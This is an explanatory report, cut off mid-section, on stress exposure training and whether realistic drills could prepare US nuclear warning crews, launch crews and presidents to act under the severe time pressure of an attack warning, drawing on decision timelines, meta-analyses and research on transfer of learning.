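# Stress exposure training and realistic exercises for missile crews and national leaders

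## Who must act in a nuclear alert, how fast, and what could they practise?

Stress exposure training prepares people to do a job under pressure. Trainees learn what stress does to them, learn skills for coping with it, and then practise the job while instructors raise the simulated stress step by step. Stress here means the state of a person facing demands that seem to exceed what they can handle, when failure would matter. The method grew out of stress inoculation training, a clinical treatment that the psychologist Donald Meichenbaum developed.

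In the United States, a chain of people would handle a warning of nuclear attack: officers who watch satellite and radar data, commanders who brief the president, the president, and the officers who would launch the missiles. Some of them drill constantly and others hardly ever. Whether any drill would help in a real alert depends largely on transfer, the degree to which what people learn in training improves their performance elsewhere, above all in the real setting. It may also depend on fidelity, how closely an exercise matches reality. Fidelity can be physical (the right switches and displays) or psychological (real uncertainty, stakes and fear), and an exercise can be high in one but low in the other.

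### From the first sensor to the launch keys

Many details of a real alert are secret. The most exact public timetable comes from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton. It covers an attack by Russian land-based missiles that take about half an hour to reach the United States. The timetable is an expert's reconstruction and has no official standing.

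| Minutes after launch | What happens in Blair's reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust |
| By 4 | Warning crews report their confidence that North America is under threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, the president and any reachable advisers join a call |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
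| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and warning crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon command centre writes and sends the coded order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
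| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the same order of events and adds much detail about how each step works. Knight-Boyle interviewed Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner. Her account is only a partial check on Blair's timings, because she took several of hers from him.

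The satellite data go to warning crews at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado; at Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs US nuclear forces; and at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. On Blair's timetable, the crews then have about three minutes to say whether their confidence in the threat is nil, medium or high. Human analysts weigh the international situation as well as the data on the display when they judge whether a warning is accurate, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out.

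Another check is the rule of "dual phenomenology". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains it as drawing on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Chambers and colleagues write that signals must meet this standard before they count as a viable threat. On Blair's timetable, though, radar detects the missiles only after the president has come on the line and heard the options, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president could order a launch before the radar data arrive. So the rule probably protects the final assessment better than the first call. The public documents don't establish how far a commander would go on satellite data alone.

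Commanders report the apparent attack and set out the options on a call known as the missile attack conference. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that increasingly senior people normally join the call until someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the duty officer at the Pentagon would probably bring the president in at once. Most of these conferences end without the president joining, and many end when the participants recognise a false warning.

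In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) reported that key advisers were often not notified in time during exercises and real incidents over the previous decade. Sometimes none of them checked in, which left the president alone on the line with the head of Strategic Command. He wrote that this officer's briefing may shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations.

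A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", that holds a short menu of prepared strikes. The president can choose from the menu, ask for something else, or wait. Planners could build a small new strike fairly fast, but not a large one. To give an order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon.

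The command centre then turns the choice into an emergency action message of about 150 characters. It contains the war plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Knight-Boyle estimates that this step can take as little as one minute.

The launch crews are last in the chain of command. Each crew has two officers, and five crews serve each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Each crew takes a sealed card from a safe, compares its codes with those in the message, enters the number of the war plan, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys at the set time. According to Blair, this checklist takes little more than a minute. Each crew's key turn counts as one vote, and two votes launch the squadron's missiles even if the other three crews refuse. Submarines take about 15 minutes to launch their missiles after the order, and no one can recall a missile after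 launch.

### How long the president has

Official figures for the total time have barely changed in four decades. Ronald Reagan received his first full briefing on the US nuclear war plan on 26 February 1982. The outline, published by the National Security Archive in *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, gave around 25 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles and only minutes for submarine-launched ones. The Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority gives a flight time of around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from the sea. Blair (2007) gives a range of 12 to 30 minutes.

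Estimates of the president's own share vary much more.

- The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow less than ten minutes.
- Blair's timetable leaves about seven, and his article of the year before spoke of six or less.
- Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrived at two or three minutes at best.

Each of these figures is calculated by subtracting an allowance for detection, assessment, briefing and launch from the flight time, not by timing a president. Small changes in those allowances change the result a lot. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* subtracted only the launch process, which it put at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. That left 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together, so a president would have less than that to decide.

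Missiles from a submarine near the coast leave even less time. If they arrive after 12 to 15 minutes, then on Blair's timetable the first warheads land while the president is still deliberating. Unless every earlier step takes less time, the decision comes too late to save the president, let alone the country's own missiles.

Reagan himself put the time at six minutes. "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?" he wrote in his memoirs.

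### Launch under attack

This haste is needed for only one option, launch under attack, which means firing missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. The option matters mainly for land-based missiles, because they sit in fixed silos whose locations an enemy knows. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off if there is enough warning. A president who is willing to lose the silo missiles can wait for better information and still retaliate.

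Analysts disagree about how strongly the system pushes a president towards launching. Chambers and colleagues point out that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. They describe the process as a loop between assessing the situation and weighing responses, in which a nuclear order is possible but not presumed. They think the pressure would be high only in a massive strike on US nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *What 'A House of Dynamite' Gets Right and Wrong* (2025), agrees that a lone missile creates no pressure to "use or lose" the force.

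Blair quoted Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that US policy rested on being able to absorb a first wave of attacks but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". Blair wrote that exercises still featured "jamming", or pressing the president to authorise retaliation quickly.

Both sides had a stake, since the Pentagon commissioned the study by Chambers and colleagues, who recommended keeping the prompt option, and Blair wanted to abolish the silo missiles altogether. Their claims conflict less than they seem to, because Chambers and colleagues mostly address what policy permits, while Blair mostly addresses what procedure and habit encourage. Procedure and habit matter more for training, because a president who has rehearsed only the fast version of the procedure may never have practised choosing to wait.

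The 1982 briefing shows another way that policy and procedure can differ. Its outline listed launch under attack among the president's options. According to the National Security Archive, military planners at the time regarded it as a matter for their own discretion, and Reagan did not have a true option of this kind until later in the decade. A rehearsal based on that briefing would have taught him that he had an option he did not yet have.

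Chambers and colleagues think a president is more likely to face a nuclear decision in a regional war, after an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon, than in a half-hour alert. In such a war, the president would have hours or days to respond. The short alert is the hardest version of the task, and prior practice would matter most there because there would be no time to learn anything during the alert.

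### Different jobs, different practice

A warning crew judges ambiguous evidence, and it can err by reporting an attack that is not happening or by dismissing one that is. In principle, crews can practise this judgement on simulated data from an attack, a harmless launch or a broken component, and instructors, who know which it was, can tell them afterwards whether they were right. The doubt of a real alert is harder to reproduce, because a crew expects something to happen during an exercise and has little reason to expect it on an ordinary night.

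Launch crews have a much narrower decision to make, which is whether the codes match. They do not assess the attack or choose the targets. Blair called the wider process "going to war by checklist", and the phrase fits the crews' part best. Crews can rehearse almost every physical step in a simulator as often as their commanders like, but they cannot rehearse knowing that the order is real.

Instructors can mark a code check as right or wrong, but they can't grade a president's decision to retaliate or wait in the same way. Presidents and their advisers could still prepare for the decision by practising with the card, learning the options in advance, getting used to the military vocabulary, and practising asking how sure the warning crews are and what the radars show. The missile attack conference, at least, can be rehearsed, as Reagan did in a simulation at the Pentagon on 17 November 1981.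 Chambers and colleagues found that military staff exercise the system routinely, whereas most senior advisers have had minimal exposure to it.

Kehler described another kind of practice to Knight-Boyle. As head of Strategic Command, he occasionally gathered his staff for a tabletop exercise on a scenario that their planning guidance did not cover. He wanted people to get used to reacting to events they had not anticipated, and he did not expect to predict the next crisis.

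There is also a case for practising the jobs together. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to the command system, including monitoring, planning and decision-making, and expect them to blur together in a crisis. "Medium confidence" may mean one thing to the crew that reports it and another to a president who hears it for the first time with a few minutes left, and separate drills would not reveal the difference.

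Artificial intelligence may be used in the warning and advice steps. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher identifies early warning, the integration of intelligence data and nuclear planning as the likely uses. US policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, but AI could increasingly supply the evidence and options they consider.

This training is hard to judge because no one has ever performed the full task for real. No president has had to choose a response to a confirmed nuclear attack, and no US launch crew has fired a nuclear missile at an enemy. Warning crews have faced false alarms, including one in 1979 after a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into the live warning system. Chambers and colleagues state that all past false missile warnings were correctly identified before a president had to make a decision. Blair agreed that even the closest calls of the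 Cold War never reached the president, but added that in the decade or so before 2018 presidents were notified several times of ambiguous threats in progress. The evidence on training is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments on people in other jobs (which report effect sizes, a standard measure of how large a difference is), drill results, the false alarms, and the few exercises in which presidents took part.

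## How does stress exposure training work, and how much does it help?

### From the clinic to the warship

In the early 1970s Meichenbaum and his colleague Cameron devised stress inoculation training for people with phobias, and therapists later used it for pain and anger as well. The name comes from vaccination, because the therapist exposed clients to enough stress to call up their defences but not enough to overwhelm them. Clients learned to monitor their own thoughts and to treat the first signs of panic as a cue to start coping. They rehearsed this in their imagination, and then in real-life assignments that grew harder.

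Operators aboard US Navy warships could detect aircraft at great distances, but they had to make sense of a lot of data in very little time. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Joan Johnston (who earlier published as Joan Hall) and Eduardo Salas, of the Navy's training research centre in Orlando, worked with James Driskell, a researcher at a small contractor, to adapt the clinical method for training people in such jobs. The Army and the Air Force paid for parts of the research.

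In *Stress Exposure Training* (1998), Driskell and Johnston describe a workplace version of Meichenbaum's clinical training. They thought the clinical version would not suit most workplaces because it relied on a skilled therapist, treated people one at a time and aimed mainly to relieve anxiety, depression and anger. An operator can feel calm and still misread a radar screen, so the new version aimed to improve performance. It kept Meichenbaum's three phases but let their content vary, because the stressors and skills depend on the job.

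### The three phases

In the first, informational phase, instructors explain why the training matters, often by citing accidents in which time pressure or overload played a part. They then describe what trainees will probably feel under stress, what will probably happen around them, and what they can do about it.

The training is thought to work largely by changing what people pay attention to. People under unfamiliar stress tend to read too much into a pounding heart, and some take it for a sign of catastrophe. Someone who expects the pounding can ignore it and keep working. Accurate expectations also make events more predictable, which makes people feel more in control. Inzana, Driskell, Salas and Johnston tested this in 1996 with a computer-based decision task. Under high stress, people who had been briefed on what to expect reported less anxiety and made fewer errors than people who had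 received only general instructions.

Driskell and Johnston also cite a 1965 study of training soldiers for nuclear combat, whose author thought accurate information was critical for reducing fear of the unknown. Reviewers for the National Research Council reached a similar view in 1988 but noted that the military usually gives people only the minimum information they need. Secrecy probably strengthens that habit in nuclear work.

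In the second phase, trainees learn to manage their own reactions, for example by noticing a distracting worry and returning to the next step of the task, or by slowing their breathing and relaxing their muscles. They also learn skills specific to the job. Operators who will have to do two tasks at once practise them together, because practising them separately doesn't seem to help when the two coincide. Crews also practise deciding what to ignore. An Eastern Airlines jet crashed in the Everglades in 1972 because its crew became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on.

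Teams need practice in working together. Stress narrows attention, and Driskell, Salas and Johnston found that this includes attention to colleagues. Members of three-person teams under stress were less likely to see the task as a shared one. Teams that had learned about this effect and practised skills such as giving each other feedback performed better under stress than teams that had not.

Overlearning, or practising a procedure well past the point of getting it right, is the skill-building technique closest to ordinary military drill. Stress reduces attention, and an automatic response needs less of it. *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments* (Driskell and Mullen, 1995), which summarised a series of reviews for the Army, reports that the extra retention from overlearning disappears after about five or six weeks, so trainees need a refresher every three or four. Retention fades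 less for physical tasks. If these figures hold for nuclear procedures, crews who drill monthly could keep most of the benefit, but a leader who rehearses once per term of office could not.

Overlearning can also make people rigid, so they keep using a drilled response after it stops being right. This is a fairly small worry for a launch crew, which must follow the same checklist every time, but a bigger one for a warning crew, which has to notice when the usual answer is wrong.

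In the third phase, trainees do the job itself while instructors add stressors. Deciding what to add is hard. Driskell, Mullen and colleagues (1992), in *Development of Quantitative Specifications for Simulating the Stress Environment*, pointed out that a researcher can tell an engineer exactly which display a simulator needs, but can offer only vague advice on how to simulate the stress of combat. They tried to work out how much noise, time pressure, fatigue or threat it takes to produce a given effect on performance.

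This practice should make the stressors familiar and build trainees' confidence. It may also lead to habituation, a weaker reaction to a stressor after repeated exposure. Some of the best evidence on this point comes from research on pressure training, which means practising a skill under simulated pressure, with or without lessons in coping. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (Low, Sandercock and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments by Oudejans and Pijpers in which dart players who practised under pressure kept up their performance in a later test under pressure. Players who had experienced the pressure without throwing darts under it got worse.

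Both the trained group and the control group stayed anxious in the final tests, and both tried harder, but the extra effort helped only the trained group perform. So the training can work without reducing anxiety, and people in these experiments seem to have learned to perform while anxious.

### Why the stress rises slowly

Training without any stress can fail to help people perform under it. In a 1984 experiment, Zakay and Wooler trained people in decision-making under calm conditions. The training improved the decisions they made in calm conditions but not those they made under time pressure. Training therefore has to include stress at some point, and most of the debate is about when to introduce it.

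Driskell and Johnston put practice under stress last because complexity and threat get in the way of learning a new skill. Raising the stress gradually also lets trainees get to know the stressors without being overwhelmed, and lets them succeed. Keinan found in 1988 that stress training worked only when trainees experienced some mastery during it. If instructors set the time pressure so high that everyone fails, trainees mostly learn to expect failure. For the same reason, Driskell and Johnston think moderately realistic stressors are enough and do not want maximum realism. Training for soldiers who may be captured, however, aims to replicate the intense stress of captivity, according to *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* (2022).

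Sports scientists disagree about how early beginners should train under pressure. *Performance Under Pressure in Sport* (Schweickle, Appaneal and colleagues, 2026), the position statement of Australia's professional body for the field, advises coaches to teach coping strategies first, raise pressure gradually and avoid pressure training while athletes are learning new skills. Low and colleagues found that novices gained about as much as experienced performers, and suggested that coaches could introduce some pressure early. But all the studies of novices they reviewed used a single session of pressure training, which is weak evidence for reordering a long course, particularly one for a complicated job.

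### What 37 studies of the clinical method found

The main evidence on the three-phase approach comes from a meta-analysis, *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996). It pooled the results of 37 studies from 1977 to 1991, with 1,837 participants and 70 separate comparisons between trained people and a control group. It covered three outcomes: performance anxiety, which is about a particular task such as an exam or a speech; state anxiety, which is how anxious a person feels at the moment; and performance itself.

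They reported each effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 if training makes no difference and approaches 1 as the two groups separate completely. For groups of equal size, the formula 2r/√(1−r²) converts r into standard deviations, the unit that most later studies use. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

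| Outcome | Comparisons | r | In standard deviations | Average trained person does better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance anxiety | 19 | .509 | 1.18 | 88% of the control group |
| State anxiety | 40 | .373 | 0.80 | 79% of the control group |
| Performance | 11 | .296 | 0.62 | 73% of the control group |

Training helped on all three outcomes, but it reduced anxiety more than it improved performance. Saunders and colleagues thought this confirmed the folk wisdom that it is easier to make people less anxious about a task than to make them better at it.

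The performance figure is the one that matters for missile crews, and it is the weakest of the three. At least five of its eleven comparisons come from studies of students and exam anxiety. Ten took place in laboratories and averaged only r = .241, or about half a standard deviation. The eleventh, a school programme with 24 participants, reported a much larger effect of .849, which pulled the average up. Only one comparison, from a 1982 dissertation on divers, involved a physically dangerous activity, and its effect on performance was close to zero (r = .05).

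Saunders and colleagues also tested what made the training work better or worse.

- **Number of sessions.** More sessions reduced anxiety further. It took six or seven to reach the average effect on performance anxiety, and four or five for state anxiety. Extra sessions did nothing for performance, perhaps because most of the courses taught people to calm down rather than to do the task.
- **Type of practice.** Acting out the coping skills improved performance far more than imagining them (.476 against .157), although only three comparisons used acting out. Imagining them did more for performance anxiety.
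- **Group size.** Larger groups gained less in performance, and on the fitted trend the benefit disappears at about 15 trainees. Two extreme cases do much to set that trend: the school programme, which the reviewers coded as individual training, and the divers, who trained in groups of about 19.
- **Type of trainee.** People with normal anxiety gained in performance as well as highly anxious people. Their gain was somewhat smaller (.237 against .352), but the difference could be due to chance. This is useful to know, because missile crews are not patients.

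Trainers without doctorates got slightly better results than trainers with them. But most of the less experienced trainers were supervised master's students, so this doesn't show that any instructor can deliver the training.

Part of the benefit came from simply receiving attention. Most studies compared trainees with people who got nothing. When the control group spent the same time on another activity, the effect on performance anxiety fell from .588 to .380 and the effect on state anxiety from .414 to .287. Only two of the performance comparisons (one was the diver study) used this stronger control. That is too few to tell whether the effect on performance would shrink too.

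Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes rather than failures, is probably a smaller problem here than usual because 17 of the 37 studies were dissertations. Saunders and colleagues calculated that it would take 117 undiscovered studies with no effect to make the performance result statistically insignificant. That number is somewhat too high because they treated several comparisons from the same study as independent, which they acknowledge inflates the significance levels but not the average effects.

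The biggest gap is in the evidence for the third phase, because too few of the studies raised stress step by step for Saunders and colleagues to test whether doing so helps. Driskell and Johnston later cited this meta-analysis as proof that the three-phase format works, but it mostly tested the clinical method theirs was based on, without the gradual exposure that gives stress exposure training its name. Driskell, Johnston and Salas also co-wrote the meta-analysis, so they were evaluating the basis of a method they were developing.

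### Practising under pressure, and what 0.67 means

Low and colleagues cover the missing part better. They pooled 14 studies, with 394 participants, in which people practised a skill under simulated pressure and then took a test under pressure. The control groups usually practised the skill just as much but without the pressure, so the comparison is stricter than most of those in the older review.

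One of the police studies shows the usual design. *Facing the fear*, a 2024 review of pressure training for musicians, describes how Oudejans tested 17 police officers. All of them shot worse at an opponent who sometimes fired back with painful soap cartridges than at cardboard targets. About half the officers then spent three one-hour sessions shooting at such an opponent, while the rest spent their sessions shooting at cardboard. Afterwards, the opponent no longer impaired the first group's shooting, but the second group did as badly against him as before.

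Across all 14 studies, the average effect was g = 0.85. Hedges' g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. One study of police SWAT trainees had an exceptionally large effect. Without it, the average was 0.67, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.94, although the paper's abstract gives the interval as 0.43 to 1.12. The figure of 0.67 is the better one to use because the remaining studies had fairly similar results.

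If scores under pressure follow a bell curve among people who practised without pressure, a gain of 0.67 standard deviations puts the average pressure-trained person at about the 75th percentile of that group. The confidence interval runs from roughly the 66th to the 83rd. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the pressure-trained one would do better about 68 per cent of the time.

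The effect on the failure rate depends on how hard the task is. On the same bell curve, if half of the control group failed a test, about a quarter of the pressure-trained group would. If only 5 per cent of the control group failed, about 1 per cent of the pressure-trained group would. The second case looks more like a code check by a well-drilled launch crew, but this estimate assumes that scores still follow the bell curve far out in its tail, and samples this small can't show whether they do.

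In one of the golf experiments, the trained group holed about 2.5 more putts out of 25, and in one of the police experiments, the trained group was 14 per cent more accurate. These are useful gains in skills that take a few seconds. Ten of the 14 studies were on sport and the other four were on police shooting, three of them with overlapping authors. None involved a task like a president's decision whether to retaliate, and only a few involved anything close to a warning crew's task.

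The average study had just 28 participants. Low and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, but they had few studies with which to test for it. They included only peer-reviewed work, so they had no dissertations to balance the published successes. They also expected most of the studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias, because psychologists seldom conceal who is in which group.

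Only one of the 14 studies tested people again after a delay. Participants were tested on the same skills and under the same kinds of pressure as in training, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to stress they had not practised. Courses of more than five sessions had the smallest average effect (0.42), but this estimate comes from three studies with conflicting results, and the interval runs from well below zero to 1.50. That is too uncertain to conclude that long courses don't work, and nobody has established how much practice is enough.

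The evidence has not improved much since. Schweickle and colleagues endorsed pressure training in June 2026, but they still relied on the meta-analysis by Low and colleagues, which showed a moderate effect. They also warned that too much pressure without support can harm athletes' wellbeing and strain their relationship with their coach.

Some newer trials rely on questionnaires, which don't show whether training improves performance. *Effects of psychological skills training on self-control, perceived physical self-defense capacity* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 36 professional wrestlers, in which the trained group's scores rose on every scale. But all the scales were questionnaires, and the researchers warn that believing you can fight off an attacker is different from being able to do it. Trainees' approval doesn't show that training works either. *Stress in surgical educational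 environments*, a 2022 review, cites a study in which 91 per cent of surgical residents rated their stress training as valuable, although it had made no difference to their anxiety.

### Trials with military trainees

*Enhancing Performance Under Stress* (2014), by RAND, a research organisation that does studies for the US Air Force, reviewed the evidence for a group much more like missile crews. These "battlefield airmen" rescue downed personnel or direct aircraft from inside enemy territory.

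The most relevant trial it found was a 2011 experiment by McClernon and colleagues. Military personnel who had never flown before received stress training and then flew a real aircraft. They flew better than a control group, according to both the aircraft's recorded data and the instructors' ratings, but did not report feeling less stressed. This fits the dart experiments and is a good reason to measure performance directly.

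In another experiment, people who learned psychological skills increased the time they could hold their breath in cold water from 25 to 44 seconds, while a control group's time fell from 24 to 21. Coping skills can therefore help a lot when the obstacle is mostly the urge to stop, but the result is less informative about whether they help people judge evidence.

Cigrang and colleagues gave Air Force recruits a course modelled on stress inoculation training, but it made no difference to how many of them graduated, which is an outcome the Air Force cares about. The course may have had little chance to help, because all the recruits had been sent for psychological evaluation and more than half of the discharges were for medical reasons.

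RAND found only one randomised study that compared the separate phases with the full course. Among nurses with stressful jobs, the full course worked best, and the coping skills taught in the second phase contributed most. But nearly all the pressure-training studies got results without teaching any coping skills. Both findings may be right, because the nurses needed help with strain that lasted for months, while the golfers and police officers had to get through only a few minutes. A nuclear alert is over in minutes, so the practice phase may matter more, but no one has tested this with a comparable task.

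### What it takes to run the training

RAND found that the Air Force already had plenty of the third phase, practice under stress. Its trainees swam with their hands and feet bound, and they shared a snorkel while instructors splashed and dunked them. Lessons about stress were inconsistent, and few trainees received systematic teaching in coping skills. Pararescue trainees received about ten hours of relevant instruction across two courses. Very few of the 18 graduates in focus groups could remember any training designed to prepare them for stress.

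They had improvised instead. Some used humour, and some relied on grim logic: "I will pass out before I die." Others were driven by fear of letting down their team, which RAND thought might lead people to hide injuries. One instructor said he and his colleagues did not plan stressors in advance but responded to how trainees were doing, for example by shouting at someone who was too slow. This puts the most stress on the people who have mastered the least, the reverse of what Driskell and Johnston recommend.

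The Navy's special forces had gone further, spending 15 to 20 per cent of their eight-week preparatory school on four skills: setting small goals, mentally rehearsing tasks, controlling arousal through breathing, and managing self-talk. Instructors resisted at first because the ideas came from psychologists outside their community. Navy psychologists told RAND that far fewer trainees dropped out after the change, but they supplied no data, and the longer preparatory course, with its physical training, could explain some of the improvement.

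RAND made nine recommendations. Several would apply to almost any organisation:

- Make sure that trainees can do the task in calm conditions before adding stress.
- Collect stressors from people who have recently done the job, including dull ones such as noise, fatigue and unclear orders.
- Teach the coping skills to instructors too, and win over commanders, so that later courses reinforce what earlier ones taught.
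- Develop measures of performance under stress, without which no one can tell whether the programme works.

It also recommended that psychologists and medical staff oversee the training, because research offers almost no guidance on which stressors to use or how much exposure is safe.

The second recommendation is awkward for nuclear forces, which can ask only the few people who have handled false alarms.

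Trainers also have to decide whether each session is for teaching or testing. The Navy gives no coaching during "Hell Week", the hardest stretch of its special forces course, because the purpose is to screen people out. Army psychologists shared some of their feedback on special forces soldiers only with the soldier concerned, so that soldiers could learn about their weaknesses without being punished for them. Simulator sessions for missile crews can serve either purpose, but crews who expect a bad score to damage their careers have good reason to hide the mistakes their instructors most need to see.

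## Does the benefit carry over to stress that was never practised?

No instructor can reproduce the fear of a real nuclear attack, so stress training can help during one only if its benefits transfer to stress that trainees have never experienced, possibly years after their last session. Psychologists were debating transfer long before anyone trained missile crews, and their theories predict different results for different people in the chain of command.

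### Why practice on one task helps with another

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who improved at one mental task, such as judging the area of rectangles, gained much less on tasks that seemed closely related. Thorndike argued that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that they share identical elements, meaning the same cues and responses. McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight* that the military's version of this idea is "train how you fight".

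On this theory, a launch crew's drills should transfer almost completely, because the safe, the card and the checklist would be the same in a real launch. A warning crew's drills should transfer to real events like the simulated ones, but much less to a false alarm whose cause nobody thought to simulate. A president who has never handled the code card has practised almost none of the task, and years of making hard decisions with advisers would help little because the cues and responses are so different.

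Shared elements can also do harm. In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood described how a practised response becomes a hindrance when the old cue calls for a new response. If nearly every drill ends with the crew correctly reporting an attack, the crew may be too quick to report one when a failed component causes a false alarm. So the mix of real and false attacks in the drills matters, as well as the number of drills.

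Psychologists call transfer "near" when the new task and setting resemble the practised ones and "far" when they don't, although they disagree about where to draw the line. Far transfer often fails even when the underlying mental operation is the same. In *The Influence of Feedback on Task-Switching Performance*, 305 people practised switching between two rules for sorting coloured shapes. The effect of practice on their switching carried over to a later test with the same shapes, but not to one with standing and sitting lions and tigers, where the change in speed was 0.002 standard deviations.

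Varied practice may help. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, summarise research on perceptual, physical and mental skills in which varied training slowed learning at first but improved performance in new situations. This is probably because people who practise under constant conditions form a habit that is fast but tied to those conditions. When the conditions keep changing, the habit keeps failing, so people have to learn how the situation works. This takes longer but lets them work out a response to something new. *Promoting Generalized Learning in Balance Recovery Interventions*, a review of research on balance, suggests that transfer may look rare partly because so many experiments train one narrow skill.

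Launch crews need little of this flexibility, but warning crews and leaders need a lot. If the theory is right, a warning crew whose drills include many unusual cases will score worse in training than a crew with routine drills, but do better when something unusual really happens. Commanders who judge programmes by drill scores would then choose the one that prepares crews less well for unusual events.

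Another theory is that people remember things best in the state in which they learned them, so they should learn to work under stress while stressed. McClernon and colleagues relied partly on this theory, but the 1964 research they cite for it used drugs to induce those states, so applying the theory to fear is somewhat speculative.

### Changing the stressor, then the task

*Does stress training generalize to novel settings?* (Driskell, Johnston and Salas, 2001) reports the most direct test of whether stress training generalises. Each participant did a laboratory task under stress three times: before training, after a short course of stress exposure training aimed at that task and stressor, and again after the researchers had changed something.

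In the first experiment, people who had trained under noise then worked under time pressure, and vice versa. In the second, the stressor stayed the same, but people who had trained on one task then did the other. In both experiments, training improved performance and reduced the stress people reported, and these benefits persisted after the stressor or task changed.

This suggests that trainees learned something fairly general, such as how to keep their attention on the work, and not only how to ignore one kind of noise. But Driskell and Johnston mention no untrained group in their 1998 chapter describing the design, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from doing the task again. Noise and time pressure are also mild stressors that most people face every week. And each experiment changed only one thing, whereas a president in a real alert would face an unfamiliar task and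 an unfamiliar kind of stress at once.

Some of the skills taught in stress training seem quite specific. Driskell and Johnston describe experiments in which people learned to read while taking dictation, but only after more than 50 hours of practising both together. A president would have to listen to a briefing, look at a menu of strikes and question a general within a few minutes. Practising each separately may not be enough.

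### From ice water to an aircraft

In the flight experiment that RAND reviewed, McClernon and colleagues went further by testing people in a real aircraft. They randomly split 30 novices from two military schools in California into two groups of 15. Everyone first practised in a simulator for ten minutes. The stress group then put one foot in ice water for five minutes while an experimenter read out three pieces of advice: keep breathing normally, concentrate on the task and ignore distractions, and watch the heading and bank angle closely. They flew the simulator for another ten minutes with the foot still in the water. The control group spent the same time rehearsing mentally and flying the simulator without the ice water.

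About ten minutes later, each participant went up in a small aircraft with an instructor and made ten turns in 15 minutes, using only the instrument display. The instructors, who also marked the flying, did not know which training each participant had received. The stress group did better by roughly one standard deviation, both in the instructors' marks and in the smoothness of the flight recorded by the aircraft. With so few participants, the true advantage could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.7 standard deviations.

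The training did not make the flight feel less stressful. It had reduced stress in an earlier experiment by McClernon, but that test used the same ice water as the training. McClernon and colleagues infer that people can get used to one stressor without becoming calmer under a different one, but that the habit of concentrating on the task carries over. If that is right, training will not make a president feel calm in a nuclear alert, but it might still help the president follow the briefing.

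The study also fits Thorndike's theory rather well, because the task hardly changed between training and test, even though the stressor changed completely. The aircraft had the same instrument display as the simulator. It is unclear which part of the training helped. The control group never heard the three pieces of advice, so the advice might have worked just as well without the ice water.

### Telling people what to expect

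Practice may not always be necessary. In *Effects of Preparatory Information on Enhancing Performance Under Stress*, Inzana and colleagues (1996) reduced anxiety and errors just by telling people what to expect. Most earlier research on such information involved medical patients. In a 1964 study, for example, researchers told patients before surgery what discomfort to expect and how to relieve it.

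Inzana and colleagues modelled their decision task on real work and had some participants do it under normal conditions for comparison. Their briefing included advice on how to counter the effects of stress. Driskell and Johnston think this advice may be the most important part, because it gives people a way to solve the problem, not only a warning about it. Under high stress, briefed participants were also more confident that they could do the task.

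This result matters for leaders because a briefing takes little time and the task involved making decisions, not steering or shooting. But it shows only that accurate information about a known stressor helps. The experimenters designed the stress, so they could describe it exactly. Someone briefing a president can describe the call, the vocabulary and the likely timing, but has to guess what the rest would be like.

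The National Academies' *Enhancing Human Performance* (1988) concluded that stress-reduction techniques work to the extent that they reduce uncertainty about important events and increase control over them. Preparing for a nuclear alert could remove much of the uncertainty about the procedure, but little of the uncertainty about whether the attack is real or what the enemy will do next, which is probably the most stressful part.

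### Pilots who did not know what was coming

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but the sessions follow a pattern, so pilots can often guess what will happen, according to the science news service Inside Science. They don't have that clue in a real emergency. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of training pilots to handle an aircraft that had become hard to control. One group knew in advance which problem they would face, while the other practised more varied scenarios and had to work out what was wrong as it happened.

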